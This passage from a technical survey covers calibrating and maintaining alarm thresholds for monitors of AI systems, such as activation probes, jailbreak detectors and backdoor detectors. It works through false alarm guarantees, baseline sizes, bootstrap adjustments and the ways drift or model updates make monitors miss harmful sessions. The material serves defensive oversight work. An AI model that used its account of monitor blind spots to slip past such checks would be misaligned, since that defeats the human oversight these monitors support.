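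| Accepted predictions compared (k) | Clean windows escalated, thresholds set per window | Clean windows escalated, thresholds set per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

At k = 5, setting thresholds per window caused nearly three times as many escalations as intended, and a tenth of the engines had about a third or more of their windows escalated. At k = 30, the original thresholds already met the target, so λ was 1 and the thresholds didn't change. Part of the improvement at k = 5 and k = 10 may come from having 50 more engines to calibrate on, since ten engines can easily be unrepresentative.

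In further simulations with k = 30, per-window thresholds averaged below 5% when observation of each machine stopped at a random point, but 9.8% when it continued until failure. Setting thresholds per trajectory reduced the 9.8% to 3.3%. These thresholds were wider, so a hidden attacker could cause a false maintenance alarm on 12.3% of healthy windows, up from 7.6%.

By the same formula, a 5% target requires at least 19 independent trajectories, and a 1% target requires at least 99, however many windows each trajectory contains. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried a 1% target with 50 engines, no finite threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm.

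Their guarantee limits the average share of an engine's windows that the monitor escalates, not the chance that an engine has any escalation. The test engines had about 100 windows each, so even a 3% share means about three escalations per engine. An operator who opens an investigation at an engine's first alarm should instead count the calibration trajectories with at least one alarm. AI monitors that block actions also need to be calibrated by trajectory, with the monitor switched on, because an agent often tries something else after a block and the monitor scores that too.

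### Drift detectors on many features

A drift detector that checks many features every day also has many chances to raise a false process alarm. The alarm unit is then the day, since one alarm on any feature is enough to start an investigation.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 features, such as age. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share aᵢ of the new batch in each bin with the reference share bᵢ:

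PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ/bᵢ).

Singh used ten bins and the usual cutoff of 0.2. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five repetitions, and the average PSI that sampling noise alone should produce.

| Batch size | Average PSI from noise | Days with an alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.036 | 0.4 |

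In a batch of 50, a bin that holds a tenth of the reference data should contain five people, but it often contains two or eight by chance. A bin with two adds 0.055 to the PSI, so four such bins are enough to pass the cutoff of 0.2. Without drift and with a large reference sample, the batch size times the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The average PSI is therefore about 9 divided by the batch size. At batch size 50, a single feature passes the cutoff on about 35% of days. With 14 independent features, at least one passes it on 99.8% of days.

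At batch size 100, the same approximation predicts about 7 alarm days, but Singh observed 29. A likely reason is that many census features take only a few values and can't fill ten equal bins. Nearly empty bins make the logarithm very large, and the approximation becomes inaccurate.

Singh recommends PSI only for batches of more than about 200, but even then a cutoff of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular false alarm rate. With the running example's 2,000 sessions a day, noise would produce an average PSI of only 0.0045. The 0.2 cutoff is more than forty times higher, so it would almost never give a false alarm, but it would also miss a good deal of real drift. A better method would be to draw many drift-free batches of the actual daily size, record the highest PSI across all features in each, and set the cutoff at a high percentile of those maxima. If days differ from one another even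 without drift, the batches should be whole past days, because random samples of sessions would hide that variation.

For detectors that return a p-value, the usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. For 14 features and a 5% daily rate, each test gets 0.36% (Singh miscalculates this as about 0.7%). Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms for three detectors while somewhat reducing their sensitivity. The paper's tables don't support this. For all three detectors, the false alarm counts are the same with and without the correction at every batch size, and the detection results include only the uncorrected versions.

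The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would give an alarm on about 15 of the 30 days, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, averaged 0.4 alarm days or fewer. The software may already have applied a correction in the version that Singh calls standard. The other two detectors test all features together, so they needed no correction for multiple tests across features.

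In principle, the correction keeps the daily false alarm rate at or below 5%, however the features depend on one another. But 5% a day can still mean a false alarm about every three weeks. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 10% requires the daily rate of 0.029% calculated earlier, which would allow only 0.002% for each of the 14 features.

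## Thresholds that guarantee a false alarm limit, and what they cost

With the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 scores, the developer in the running example gets a false alarm rate of 1% on average, but there is a 44% chance that the rate is higher. Raising the threshold would reduce that chance, but the monitor would miss more harmful sessions. How far to raise it depends on whether the developer wants the false alarm rate to meet a target on average or to stay under a limit.

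### Two criteria for adjusting a limit

The statisticians Albers and Kallenberg proposed a criterion for each of these aims, as Does and colleagues recount. Let α be the target or limit for the false alarm rate, and p(B) the true rate for a baseline sample B. Under the bias criterion, the rate must equal the target on average over baselines:

E[p(B)] = α.

Under the exceedance probability criterion, the rate may exceed the limit only with a small probability δ, such as 5% or 10%:

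P(p(B) > α) ≤ δ.

*Are estimated control charts in control?* (Albers and Kallenberg, 2001) uses exceedance probabilities to correct charts that assume normal data. A looser version allows some overshoot. For example, the false alarm rate may exceed 1.25% with probability 5%.

Designers can also apply the bias criterion to the average run length (ARL), and the two versions can conflict. In the running example, designers would have to lower the threshold to the sixth-highest score to bring the average ARL down from 125 sessions to 100, which raises the chance of a false alarm within the first 20 sessions from 17.9% to 21.1%.

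A few very long runs inflate the average ARL, and the designer can offset them only by lowering the threshold for every baseline, including those that already caused too many false alarms. *On the Use of the Expected ARL Metric for Control Charts* concluded that the average ARL is a less suitable target once a chart uses estimated limits. Averages are still common. For example, Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, judges a baseline of 100 samples by the bias of about 1% in an average run length.

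The exceedance criterion has no such conflict. For independent sessions, the conditional ARL is 1/p(B), so requiring a false alarm rate of at most 1% is the same as requiring an ARL of at least 100.

### Choosing a certified rank

A threshold that meets the exceedance criterion for single observations is a tolerance limit, which is a bound that covers at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. The Beta law gives one for any continuous score distribution. Gao uses it to certify thresholds for AI monitors, as follows:

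1. Choose the limit α and the failure probability δ before looking at any scores.
2. Collect m independent benign units, record one score for each, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. For each rank r, compute an upper bound U(r) that the false alarm rate stays below with probability 1 − δ when the threshold is the r-th highest score. This is the value of x at which the chance of fewer than r successes in m trials, each with success probability x, equals δ.
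4. Choose the largest r for which U(r) ≤ α, and raise an alarm on any score strictly above the r-th highest.
5. If even U(1) is above α, certify no threshold.

The table applies this to the 500 baseline sessions with δ = 5%. The last column gives the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches at the average false alarm rate, assuming that benign scores follow a normal distribution and that harmful sessions score three standard deviations higher.

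| Threshold | Average false alarm rate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-highest | 1.0% | 1.82% | 44% | 75% |
| Fourth-highest | 0.8% | 1.54% | 26% | 72% |
| Third-highest | 0.6% | 1.25% | 12% | 69% |
| Second-highest | 0.4% | 0.95% | 4% | 64% |
| Highest | 0.2% | 0.60% | 0.7% | 55% |

For a 1% limit, the developer has to use the second-highest score as the threshold. This reduces expected false alarms from 20 a day to 8, but detection also falls from 75% to 64%. A developer who would rather hire more reviewers can use the same table. With enough staff for 36 alarms a day, the fifth-highest score meets a limit of 1.82%.

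Trying every rank doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the upper bounds depend on m, r and δ but not on the scores. The guarantee would be weaker if a developer tried several baselines and kept the one with the lowest threshold. It covers only one threshold and one population of benign sessions, so, as Gao points out, it does not hold separately for each user group or jointly over repeated redeployments. If a developer drew a fresh baseline every month and each threshold had a 5% chance of exceeding the false alarm limit, the chance that at least one of twelve did so would be 46%.

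A threshold set at the second-highest score has a 4% chance of exceeding the false alarm limit, and one set at the third-highest has a 12% chance, so no score gives the intended 5%. Goedhart and colleagues therefore use Young and Mathew's method, which interpolates between neighbouring scores. Here it would put the threshold 88% of the way from the third-highest score to the second-highest. The chance of exceeding the limit is then only approximately 5%, but it must lie between 4% and 12%.

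### The smallest baseline that can support a limit

The most cautious threshold that a baseline can supply is its highest score. That threshold has a false alarm rate above α only if none of the m baseline scores falls in the top share α of all benign scores. Each score misses that top share with probability 1 − α, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

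m ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − α).

With δ = 5%, the developer needs at least 29 units for a 10% limit, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the limit. Increasing confidence takes less additional data than lowering the limit. For a 1% limit, cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum only from 299 to 459, while cutting the limit tenfold takes about ten times as much data.

Goedhart and colleagues give larger minimums because their charts also signal on unusually low values. With the same 5% failure probability, they need 93 observations for a 5% false alarm limit, 473 for 1%, and 1,756 for the 0.27% of a three-sigma chart. A two-sided chart uses the lowest and highest baseline values as limits, so its false alarm rate has the same distribution as that of a one-sided threshold at the second-highest score. Certifying that score in the running example therefore also takes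 473 sessions, so its 500 are barely enough. Certifying the third-highest score would take 628 sessions, and the fifth-highest 913.

With less data than the minimum, a developer can loosen the false alarm limit, accept a larger δ, or collect more data. Goedhart and colleagues also tested extrapolating beyond the highest and lowest observations. They aimed for a 10% chance of exceeding a 1% false alarm limit, which requires at least 388 observations. With 250 observations, the false alarm rate exceeded 1% in 16% to 18% of simulated baselines, and with 100, it did so in 22% to 28%. They recommend looser settings over extrapolation, partly because extrapolated thresholds can be so extreme that the chart detects very little.

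Gao's test of web-browsing agents had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on false alarms. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao warns against reporting its false alarm rate of zero as a success.

### The price in missed detections

Guaranteeing the false alarm limit reduces detection because the threshold must include a margin for an unlucky baseline sample. More baseline data shrinks that margin. The table shows the certified rank for a 1% limit at δ = 5%, under the same assumptions about harmful sessions.

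| Baseline sessions | Certified rank | Average false alarm rate | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.40% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 13 | 0.65% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 84 | 0.84% | 73% |
| Exact distribution known | – | 1.00% | 75% |

Going from 500 sessions to 10,000, or five days of traffic, recovers most of the lost detection.

The detection figures hold at the average false alarm rate. When detection is averaged over baselines instead, it is about 74% of harmful sessions with the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 scores and about 60% with it at the second-highest. The gap is wider because the threshold is sometimes much too high, which the exceedance criterion does not prevent. With the second-highest score, one baseline in 20 gives a false alarm rate below 0.07% and detection of 43% or less. The developer would see very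 few alarms and might conclude that the monitor was working very well.

Gao compared an ordinary percentile threshold with a certified one on a real probe that predicts from a language model's activations whether the model will refuse a request. The baseline had 372 requests. For a 10% target false alarm rate, the percentile threshold caught 81.3% of refusals and the certified threshold caught 77.8%. The measured false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 8.7% with the certified threshold. For a 5% target, detection fell from 74.8% to 71.9%. These losses of about three percentage points are much smaller than the 11 points in the running example, as one would expect when the baseline has many more scores above the threshold.

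Assuming a distribution can also reduce the loss of detection. If the developer knows that benign scores are normally distributed, the tolerance limit from 500 scores is 2.475 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean, instead of 2.326. The monitor then detects about 70% of attacks, compared with 64% for the certified rank. Goedhart and colleagues found a similar difference for two-sided charts with a 1% limit and a 90% guarantee. For a shift of two standard deviations, a chart with known limits would signal on 28% of observations. With 500 baseline observations, the normal method signalled on 25% and the rank method on 20%. With 2,500, the normal method signalled on 27% and the rank method on 25%.

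*Estimation in Shewhart control charts* (2000) concluded that corrected charts reduce the recommended baseline from 300 observations to 40 while remaining powerful. Forty normal scores are enough to compute a tolerance limit, but at the strictness used here, that limit is 2.94 estimated standard deviations above the mean, and the monitor catches only about 52% of harmful sessions. If the scores aren't assumed to follow a normal distribution, 40 of them can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 7.2%.

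Assuming that the data are normal is risky. Goedhart and colleagues tested normal tolerance limits on skewed and heavy-tailed data, with the limits set so that the false alarm rate should exceed 0.27% for only 10% of baselines. The rate exceeded 0.27% for at least 98% of simulated baselines, and increasing the baseline from 100 to 2,500 observations did not help. With the rank method, the rate exceeded 0.27% for 9% to 10% of baselines once they had 1,500 observations. *Exceedance probabilities for parametric control charts* proposes fitting a broader family of distributions as a compromise when there is too little data for the rank method. This is hard to justify for an AI monitor with plenty of traffic, since more baseline data would remove the need for it.

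### A bootstrap for CUSUM charts

A CUSUM chart's false alarms depend on the whole distribution of scores and on how errors accumulate, so a developer can't simply pick a rank. Gandy and Kvaløy find the adjustment by bootstrapping, which means drawing artificial samples from the data to see how much an estimate would vary. For a CUSUM with a target ARL of 100 and a 90% guarantee, the steps are:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the n baseline observations. Compute the naive limit, which would give an ARL of 100 if those estimates were exactly right.
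2. Treat the estimated distribution as the truth and draw 1,000 artificial baselines of n observations from it.
3. For each artificial baseline, estimate the mean and standard deviation again. Then compute two limits for a chart that uses these new estimates. One is the naive limit, computed as if the new estimates were right. The other is the correct limit, which is available because the "true" distribution in this exercise is known.
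4. Record the logarithm of the naive limit minus the logarithm of the correct one. A negative difference means that the naive limit was too low.
5. Find the 10th percentile of the 1,000 differences, d*, and multiply the original naive limit by exp(−d*).

If the real baseline has the same kind of error as the artificial ones, the adjusted limit is high enough in about 90% of cases. Taking logarithms brings this share closer to 90%. In simulations with 50 baseline observations from a normal distribution, the adjusted limit reached the target 89.6% of the time with logarithms and 88.1% without them.

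In *spcadjust*, a paper on their free software for the method, Gandy and Kvaløy give an example with 100 simulated baseline observations and a target ARL of 500. The true mean and standard deviation were 0 and 1, but the estimates were −0.028 and 0.921. The naive limit was 4.1 and the adjusted limit was 5.5. Siegmund's approximation gives a true ARL of about 225 for the naive chart and about 790 for the adjusted one. The adjustment increases the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from about 7.6 observations to 10.

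Gandy and Kvaløy report only a slight increase in detection time in their larger simulations. The same approximation gives figures for their simplest chart, which has a target ARL of 100 and a known standard deviation. With 50 baseline observations, a 90% guarantee raises the limit from 2.84 to about 3.85. If the estimated mean is correct, the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation increases from 6 observations to 8. With 500 baseline observations, the limit is about 3.11 and the detection time is 6.6 observations.

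Step 2 can draw the artificial baselines from a fitted distribution, such as a normal curve (a parametric bootstrap), or resample the actual baseline observations at random with replacement (a nonparametric bootstrap). The nonparametric version requires no assumption about the distribution and worked well for CUSUM charts on skewed data, especially with 500 observations, where the parametric version missed its target.

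For Shewhart charts, however, Gandy and Kvaløy mainly recommend the parametric version. A Shewhart limit depends on the far tail, and resampling 500 scores can never produce a score above the highest of them. The artificial baselines therefore contain no information about scores above that, where the limit may belong. But the parametric version requires fitting a curve, which brings back the risk of choosing the wrong one. Goedhart and colleagues combined the bootstrap with a flexible family of curves and aimed for a 10% failure rate. On one strongly skewed distribution, the limit failed in every simulated baseline at every sample size. An item threshold doesn't need the bootstrap, because the certified rank gives an exact answer without fitting anything.

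Does and colleagues note that the bootstrap gives a somewhat different limit each time it runs, and they pass on the advice to run it perhaps 100 times and average the results. For CUSUM charts of a mean, they prefer a method in *An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean* (2019), which works out the distribution of the conditional ARL for normal data and comes with tables of adjusted limits.

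### Whether the guarantees are too cautious

Does and colleagues strongly encourage practitioners to use the exceedance criterion, and say it reduces false alarms with "minimal effects on detecting process changes". Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne (2015), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, similarly found that the adjustment that guaranteed a minimum ARL for charts of variances did not hurt detection much.

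Knoth finds such guarantees too conservative and hard to explain, and would instead limit the average chance of a false alarm within a planned period. Even this milder adjustment can slow detection considerably. For a two-sided EWMA chart with 50 baseline samples of five, it raised the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation from 49 observations to 173. According to Knoth, a guarantee would add substantially more delay.

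Much of the disagreement arises because the sides want to detect changes of different sizes. Suppose that each day a developer plots one normally distributed summary of the scores. The developer knows the summary's standard deviation, estimates its mean from 50 days, and aims for a 10% chance of any false alarm in a year. The table compares three ways to set a one-sided Shewhart limit. Detection times assume the estimated mean is correct.

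| Method | Limit, in standard deviations | Chance of a false alarm in a year, unluckiest 1 in 20 | Days to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore estimation error | 3.44 | 22% or more | about 140 | 3.0 |
| Knoth's criterion | 3.47 | 20% or more | about 150 | 3.1 |
| 95% guarantee | 3.68 | 10% or more | about 270 | 4.0 |

The guarantee delays detection of a large rise by one day, which is consistent with the description by Does and colleagues. It nearly doubles the delay for a small rise, and its only benefit is to lower an unlucky developer's chance of one false investigation in a year from 20% to 10%. Knoth's criterion is the better choice here. It would be less attractive if the standard deviation also had to be estimated from the 50 days, since the unlucky charts would then be much worse.

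Knoth's criterion doesn't suit item alarms, since the developer expects some false ones every day. The objection about communication is also weaker for item alarms, because "We are 95% confident that at most 1% of benign sessions set off an alarm" is not hard to explain.

Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga (2017), in *The np Chart with Guaranteed In-control Average Run Lengths*, found that np charts, which plot the number of defective items in samples of a fixed size, sometimes need no adjustment. One plausible reason is that counts are whole numbers, so the limit is often stricter than the target requires. Suppose a developer checks 100 sessions a day for a minor fault that normally affects an estimated 1% of them, and wants a false alarm on at most 0.27% of days. An alarm at five or more faults would go off on 0.34% of days, which exceeds the target, but an alarm at six or more would go off on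 only 0.05%. With the limit at six, the chart would still meet its target if the true normal fault rate were as high as about 1.4%, so it can tolerate a moderate error in the estimate.

In the same paper, Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga also propose designing charts that guarantee both a long enough run before a false alarm and a short enough run after a change. That would deal with the overly quiet monitor described above. Gao similarly fixes a minimum detection rate of 80% in advance, alongside the false alarm limit. If no threshold meets both requirements, the developer needs a better monitor or a larger baseline.

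### Weighing false alarms against misses

A limit of 1% with 95% confidence is a convention, and how strict the limit should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Gao defines a threshold's value as the benefit of detections minus the cost of false alarms and of running the monitor. Suppose again that one session in 10,000 is harmful, or one every five days. Raising the threshold from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest avoids about 12 false alarms a day but misses one more harmful session about every 44 days, so it avoids roughly 530 false alarms for each additional miss.

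If a review takes ten minutes, those 530 alarms take about 88 hours to review. A developer willing to spend more time than that to catch one harmful session should keep the lower threshold, as long as the reviewers can read every alarm. If harmful sessions were ten times as common, the break-even point would be about nine hours. A false alarm does very little harm if it only sends a session to a second classifier, so there is hardly any reason to give up detections for a guarantee. It does more harm if it blocks a customer, who gains nothing from the extra detection.

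When reviewers have a fixed capacity, each false alarm beyond that capacity reduces the share of harmful sessions they see. Suppose they can read 20 alarms a day and choose at random when there are more. With the fifth-highest score as the threshold, one baseline in 20 produces 36 or more false alarms a day. At 36, the monitor flags 82% of harmful sessions, but the reviewers see only 45%. Averaged over all baselines, and ignoring variation from day to day, they see about 65% of harmful sessions with either the third-highest or the fifth-highest score, and 60% with the second-highest. The third-highest score has a 12% chance of exceeding the 1% false alarm limit, compared with 44% for the fifth-highest. For this review team, accepting about a 10% chance of exceeding the limit is better than the usual 5% or no guarantee.

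## How drift in ordinary traffic changes a fixed threshold

If the developer sets the threshold at the second-highest of 500 baseline scores, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of benign sessions will set off an alarm. This holds only for sessions like those in the baseline. If scores are normally distributed and benign deployed sessions score half a standard deviation higher, the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds 1% rises from 4% to 67%. A larger baseline makes the threshold more sensitive to drift. With 10,000 sessions, the threshold that gives the same 95% confidence is the 84th-highest score, which leaves less margin below the 1% limit, and the same drift would almost certainly push the rate above it.

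### The premises behind a percentile threshold

A developer who uses a percentile threshold observes that about 1% of benign evaluation sessions scored above τ, and concludes that about 1% of benign deployed sessions will too. The argument needs five premises:

1. The evaluation sessions are independent units, such as unrelated tasks.
2. There are enough of them for the share above τ in the sample to be close to the share in the population they came from.
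3. The baseline is clean, meaning that every session in it is benign.
4. The scoring function is unchanged, so a given session would get the same score in deployment as in the evaluation.
5. Benign deployed sessions come from the same distribution as benign evaluation sessions.

A claim about evaluation sessions in general depends on independent sessions, a large enough sample and a clean baseline. A developer can fix problems with any of these through more or better baseline data, for instance by adding task templates or removing harmful sessions that slipped in. Extending the claim to deployment also depends on the scoring function staying the same and on evaluation and deployment sessions coming from the same distribution. Gao calls this step transport and points out that more calibration data can't guarantee it.

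Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give an exact formula for what happens when it fails. Take the score that a share u of benign evaluation sessions exceed, and let g(u) be the share of benign deployed sessions that exceed it. If deployed scores are independent of the baseline sample, the false alarm rate in deployment is

g(p(B)),

where p(B) is the rate on evaluation sessions and follows the Beta law. Without drift, g(u) = u. More baseline data brings p(B) closer to 1%, so the deployed rate gets closer to g(1%), however far that is from 1%.

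A larger baseline sample makes the false-alarm rate after drift more predictable, but does not bring it back to the target. If normal scores drift up by half a standard deviation, a threshold set at the fifth-highest of 500 baseline scores, which targets a 1% rate, produces a deployed rate between 1.5% and 5.6% in the middle 90% of baseline samples. With the threshold at the 100th-highest of 10,000, which has the same target, the range narrows to between 2.9% and 3.9%. Ramos and colleagues found the same pattern when the spread of the scores changed, with performance degrading by about the same amount whether they used 50, 200 or 1,000 calibration points.

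The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold τ depends only on the share of benign sessions that score above τ. Traffic can change a great deal without affecting that rate if the changes are confined to low-scoring sessions.

### Where drift comes from

Some drift is present at launch, because developers choose the evaluation tasks and users choose the deployed ones, and more occurs later. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.1 billion requests to a platform that serves thousands of language models. Over the year, inputs grew longer, outputs grew shorter, and chat requests took over from plain text completion. *State of AI* (2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, handled a negligible share of its tokens in early 2025 and more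 than half by late that year. Neither study ran a monitor on the traffic, so they show that a monitor's inputs change within months but not how far off any threshold would be.

A new mix of tasks is the easiest kind of drift to calculate. Suppose a new task type makes up 10% of traffic and sets off alarms in 10% of its benign sessions, while everything else stays at 1%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%,

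or 38 false alarms a day instead of 20. The 200 sessions of the new type produce 20 of them, more than the other 1,800 sessions combined. If scores are normal, the new type scores about one standard deviation higher than the rest, so the average over all traffic rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Had every session's score risen by that tenth instead, the false alarm rate would be 1.3%. The average score is therefore a poor guide to the number of alarms.

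The false alarm rate can also rise when the mix of tasks changes, even if the baseline already includes every type of task. Suppose the rate is 5.5% for security work and 0.5% for everything else. If security work is 10% of sessions, the overall rate is 1%. If it grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 2%, even though the rate for each kind of session is unchanged.

Longer sessions give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. As calculated earlier, tripling the number of actions per session nearly triples the false alarm rate if actions are independent. New tools add content that the baseline could not have included, such as the commands and error messages an agent produces once it has access to a terminal. A monitor trained on examples of hacking may then give high scores to ordinary system administration.

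Seasonal changes repeat. Nixon and colleagues found that, throughout the year, traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (in UTC) and fell at night and on weekends. If weekday office work scores higher than weekend hobby projects, a baseline collected over a weekend will set the threshold too low for weekdays. A baseline that covers the full cycle gets the average alarm rate right, though reviewers will still be busier on some days. Covering the full cycle is practical when it lasts a week but much less so when it lasts a year, as with tax deadlines or exam seasons.

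An update to the monitored model can cause drift in two ways. The new model may write differently or take different steps, which changes the input to any monitor that reads its output. The update also changes the model's hidden states, so an activation probe can give even identical text a different score. A baseline the developer scored with the old model then won't help, even if its text is perfectly representative.

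The scoring function can also change while the monitored model stays the same. If a monitor runs on a language model from an outside company, the company may replace that model with a new version. Some detectors compare each prompt with stored examples, and changing the examples changes the scores. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) replaced 200 of the 1,600 examples in a detector of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On one model, detection of one family of jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 100%, even though they had reset the threshold to the same target false alarm rate.

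### Why extreme thresholds are fragile

The table shows what happens to a fixed threshold when benign scores are normally distributed and all rise by the same amount.

| False alarm rate without drift | Scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations | By 0.5 | By 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.06% | 0.33% |

If the mean score of ordinary traffic rises by half a standard deviation, a 10% false alarm rate roughly doubles, a 1% rate more than triples, and a 0.1% rate increases almost fivefold. In the running example, reviewers would get 68 false alarms a day after that rise, and 185 after a rise of a full standard deviation.

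The reason is that a normal curve falls more and more steeply, in relative terms, further from its centre. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the old mean and scores rise by δ standard deviations, the height of the curve at the threshold grows by a factor of

exp(δz − δ²/2).

If normally distributed scores drift upward by half a standard deviation (δ = 0.5), scores at the 1% threshold (z = 2.33) become 2.8 times as common, and scores at the 0.1% threshold (z = 3.09) become 4.1 times as common. The factor is larger for higher scores, so the false alarm rate grows by more than these figures. Estimation error is minor by comparison. When developers set a 1% threshold from 10,000 baseline sessions, one in 20 has a true false alarm rate above 1.17%, while a drift of only a tenth of a standard deviation raises the rate from 1% to 1.3%.

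If benign scores cluster near zero and have an exponential tail, which is heavier than a normal tail, a rise of half a standard deviation in the scores multiplies the false alarm rate by 1.65, whether the rate started at 1% or 0.1%. This increase is smaller than in the normal case, and the stricter threshold is no more sensitive to drift than the looser one.

When the spread of scores grows, the error rate rises by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, for both normal and exponential distributions. Ramos and colleagues consider scores that are the absolute values of normal errors. If the spread grows by 10%, an error rate designed to be 10% becomes about 13%. By their formula, 1% becomes 1.9% and 0.1% becomes 0.28%. For an exponential distribution, the same increase in spread raises 1% to 1.5% and 0.1% to 0.19%. A developer rarely knows the shape of the tail or the kind of drift to expect,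 so the normal table is best read as a warning about how large the effect can be, and the actual effect has to be measured.

### When scores drift down

Drift can also lower scores. If every score falls by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.24%, or about 5 false alarms a day instead of 20. Under the earlier assumption that harmful sessions score three standard deviations above benign ones, detection falls from 75% to 57%. If scores fall by a full standard deviation, the monitor raises less than one false alarm a day and detects 37% of harmful sessions.

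Reviewers are unlikely to notice that a threshold has become too high, because missed sessions produce no alarms and fewer false alarms look like an improvement. A threshold that has become too low causes complaints within days. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the drop in detection from 75% to 57% means about 11 true alarms in 100 days instead of 15, which is well within ordinary variation.

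Long prompts had a similar effect on one of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested. The probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, and they had chosen its threshold on short prompts. On very long ones, its false alarm rate on ordinary coding requests fell from 1.05% to 0.5%, while the share of attacks it missed rose from 14% to 99%. The likely reason is that one harmful request has almost no weight in an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A developer who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that the probe worked well on long prompts.

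Tehabsim and colleagues found a milder case in a jailbreak detector. The detector was meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, but it flagged only 2.6% and 1.6% in two collections of real user traffic. Resetting the threshold on real traffic raised its average detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%. The detector still performed poorly, so the high threshold explained only part of its failure.

### Lost ranking and a moved operating point

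A monitor can do worse after drift because it no longer separates harmful sessions from benign ones, or because it still separates them but the threshold is in the wrong place. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random harmful session scores higher than a random benign one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The operating point is the pair of false alarm and detection rates that a threshold produces.

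The table compares several kinds of drift in the running example, assuming the true false alarm rate starts at exactly 1%. The last column shows detection after the developer resets the threshold to restore the 1% rate.

| Change in scores, in standard deviations | AUROC | False alarm rate, old threshold | Harmful sessions caught, old threshold | Caught after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
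| All rise by 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.4% | 88% | 75% |
| All fall by 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.24% | 57% | 75% |
| Only benign scores rise by 0.5 | 0.96 | 3.4% | 75% | 57% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% | 37% |

When all scores shift by the same amount, a new threshold restores the original performance. When benign and harmful scores move closer together, a new threshold can restore the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, so the developer needs a better monitor. If only harmful scores fall, the false alarm rate doesn't change, so checking benign traffic can't reveal the problem.

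*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for which the type of traffic affects error rates at a fixed threshold much more than it affects how well the monitor ranks attacks above harmless requests. The monitor uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens for the large model to accept or reject. If an attacker triggers a hidden backdoor in the large model, the draft model usually fails to predict the response and the acceptance rate drops, so an unusually low rate raises an alarm. But the average acceptance rate for harmless requests ranged from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for maths problems, so a threshold calibrated on maths could flag many ordinary summaries. The AUROC was at least 0.965 for maths, chat and code, and 0.874 for summaries, where harmless acceptance rates varied more.

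Tehabsim and colleagues report that one detector, with an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of jailbreaks, caught 11% of them at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The jailbreaks' scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold, so a slight drift in either direction could decide whether the detector caught nearly all of them or almost none. On another model, a different detector had an AUROC of 0.09 for the same family. It scored most of these jailbreaks below most benign prompts, so moving its threshold could not have made it useful.

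Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, froze the probes, and measured their AUROC again after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information lost that much in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for refusals. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still carried the information but in a somewhat different form.

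These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can damage a probe's ranking, but weaker evidence that quantization is safe for a fixed threshold. If an update raised every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC would stay the same while the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 3.4%. A developer who quantizes a model should rescore the benign baseline as well as checking the AUROC.

### Telling drift from an unlucky baseline

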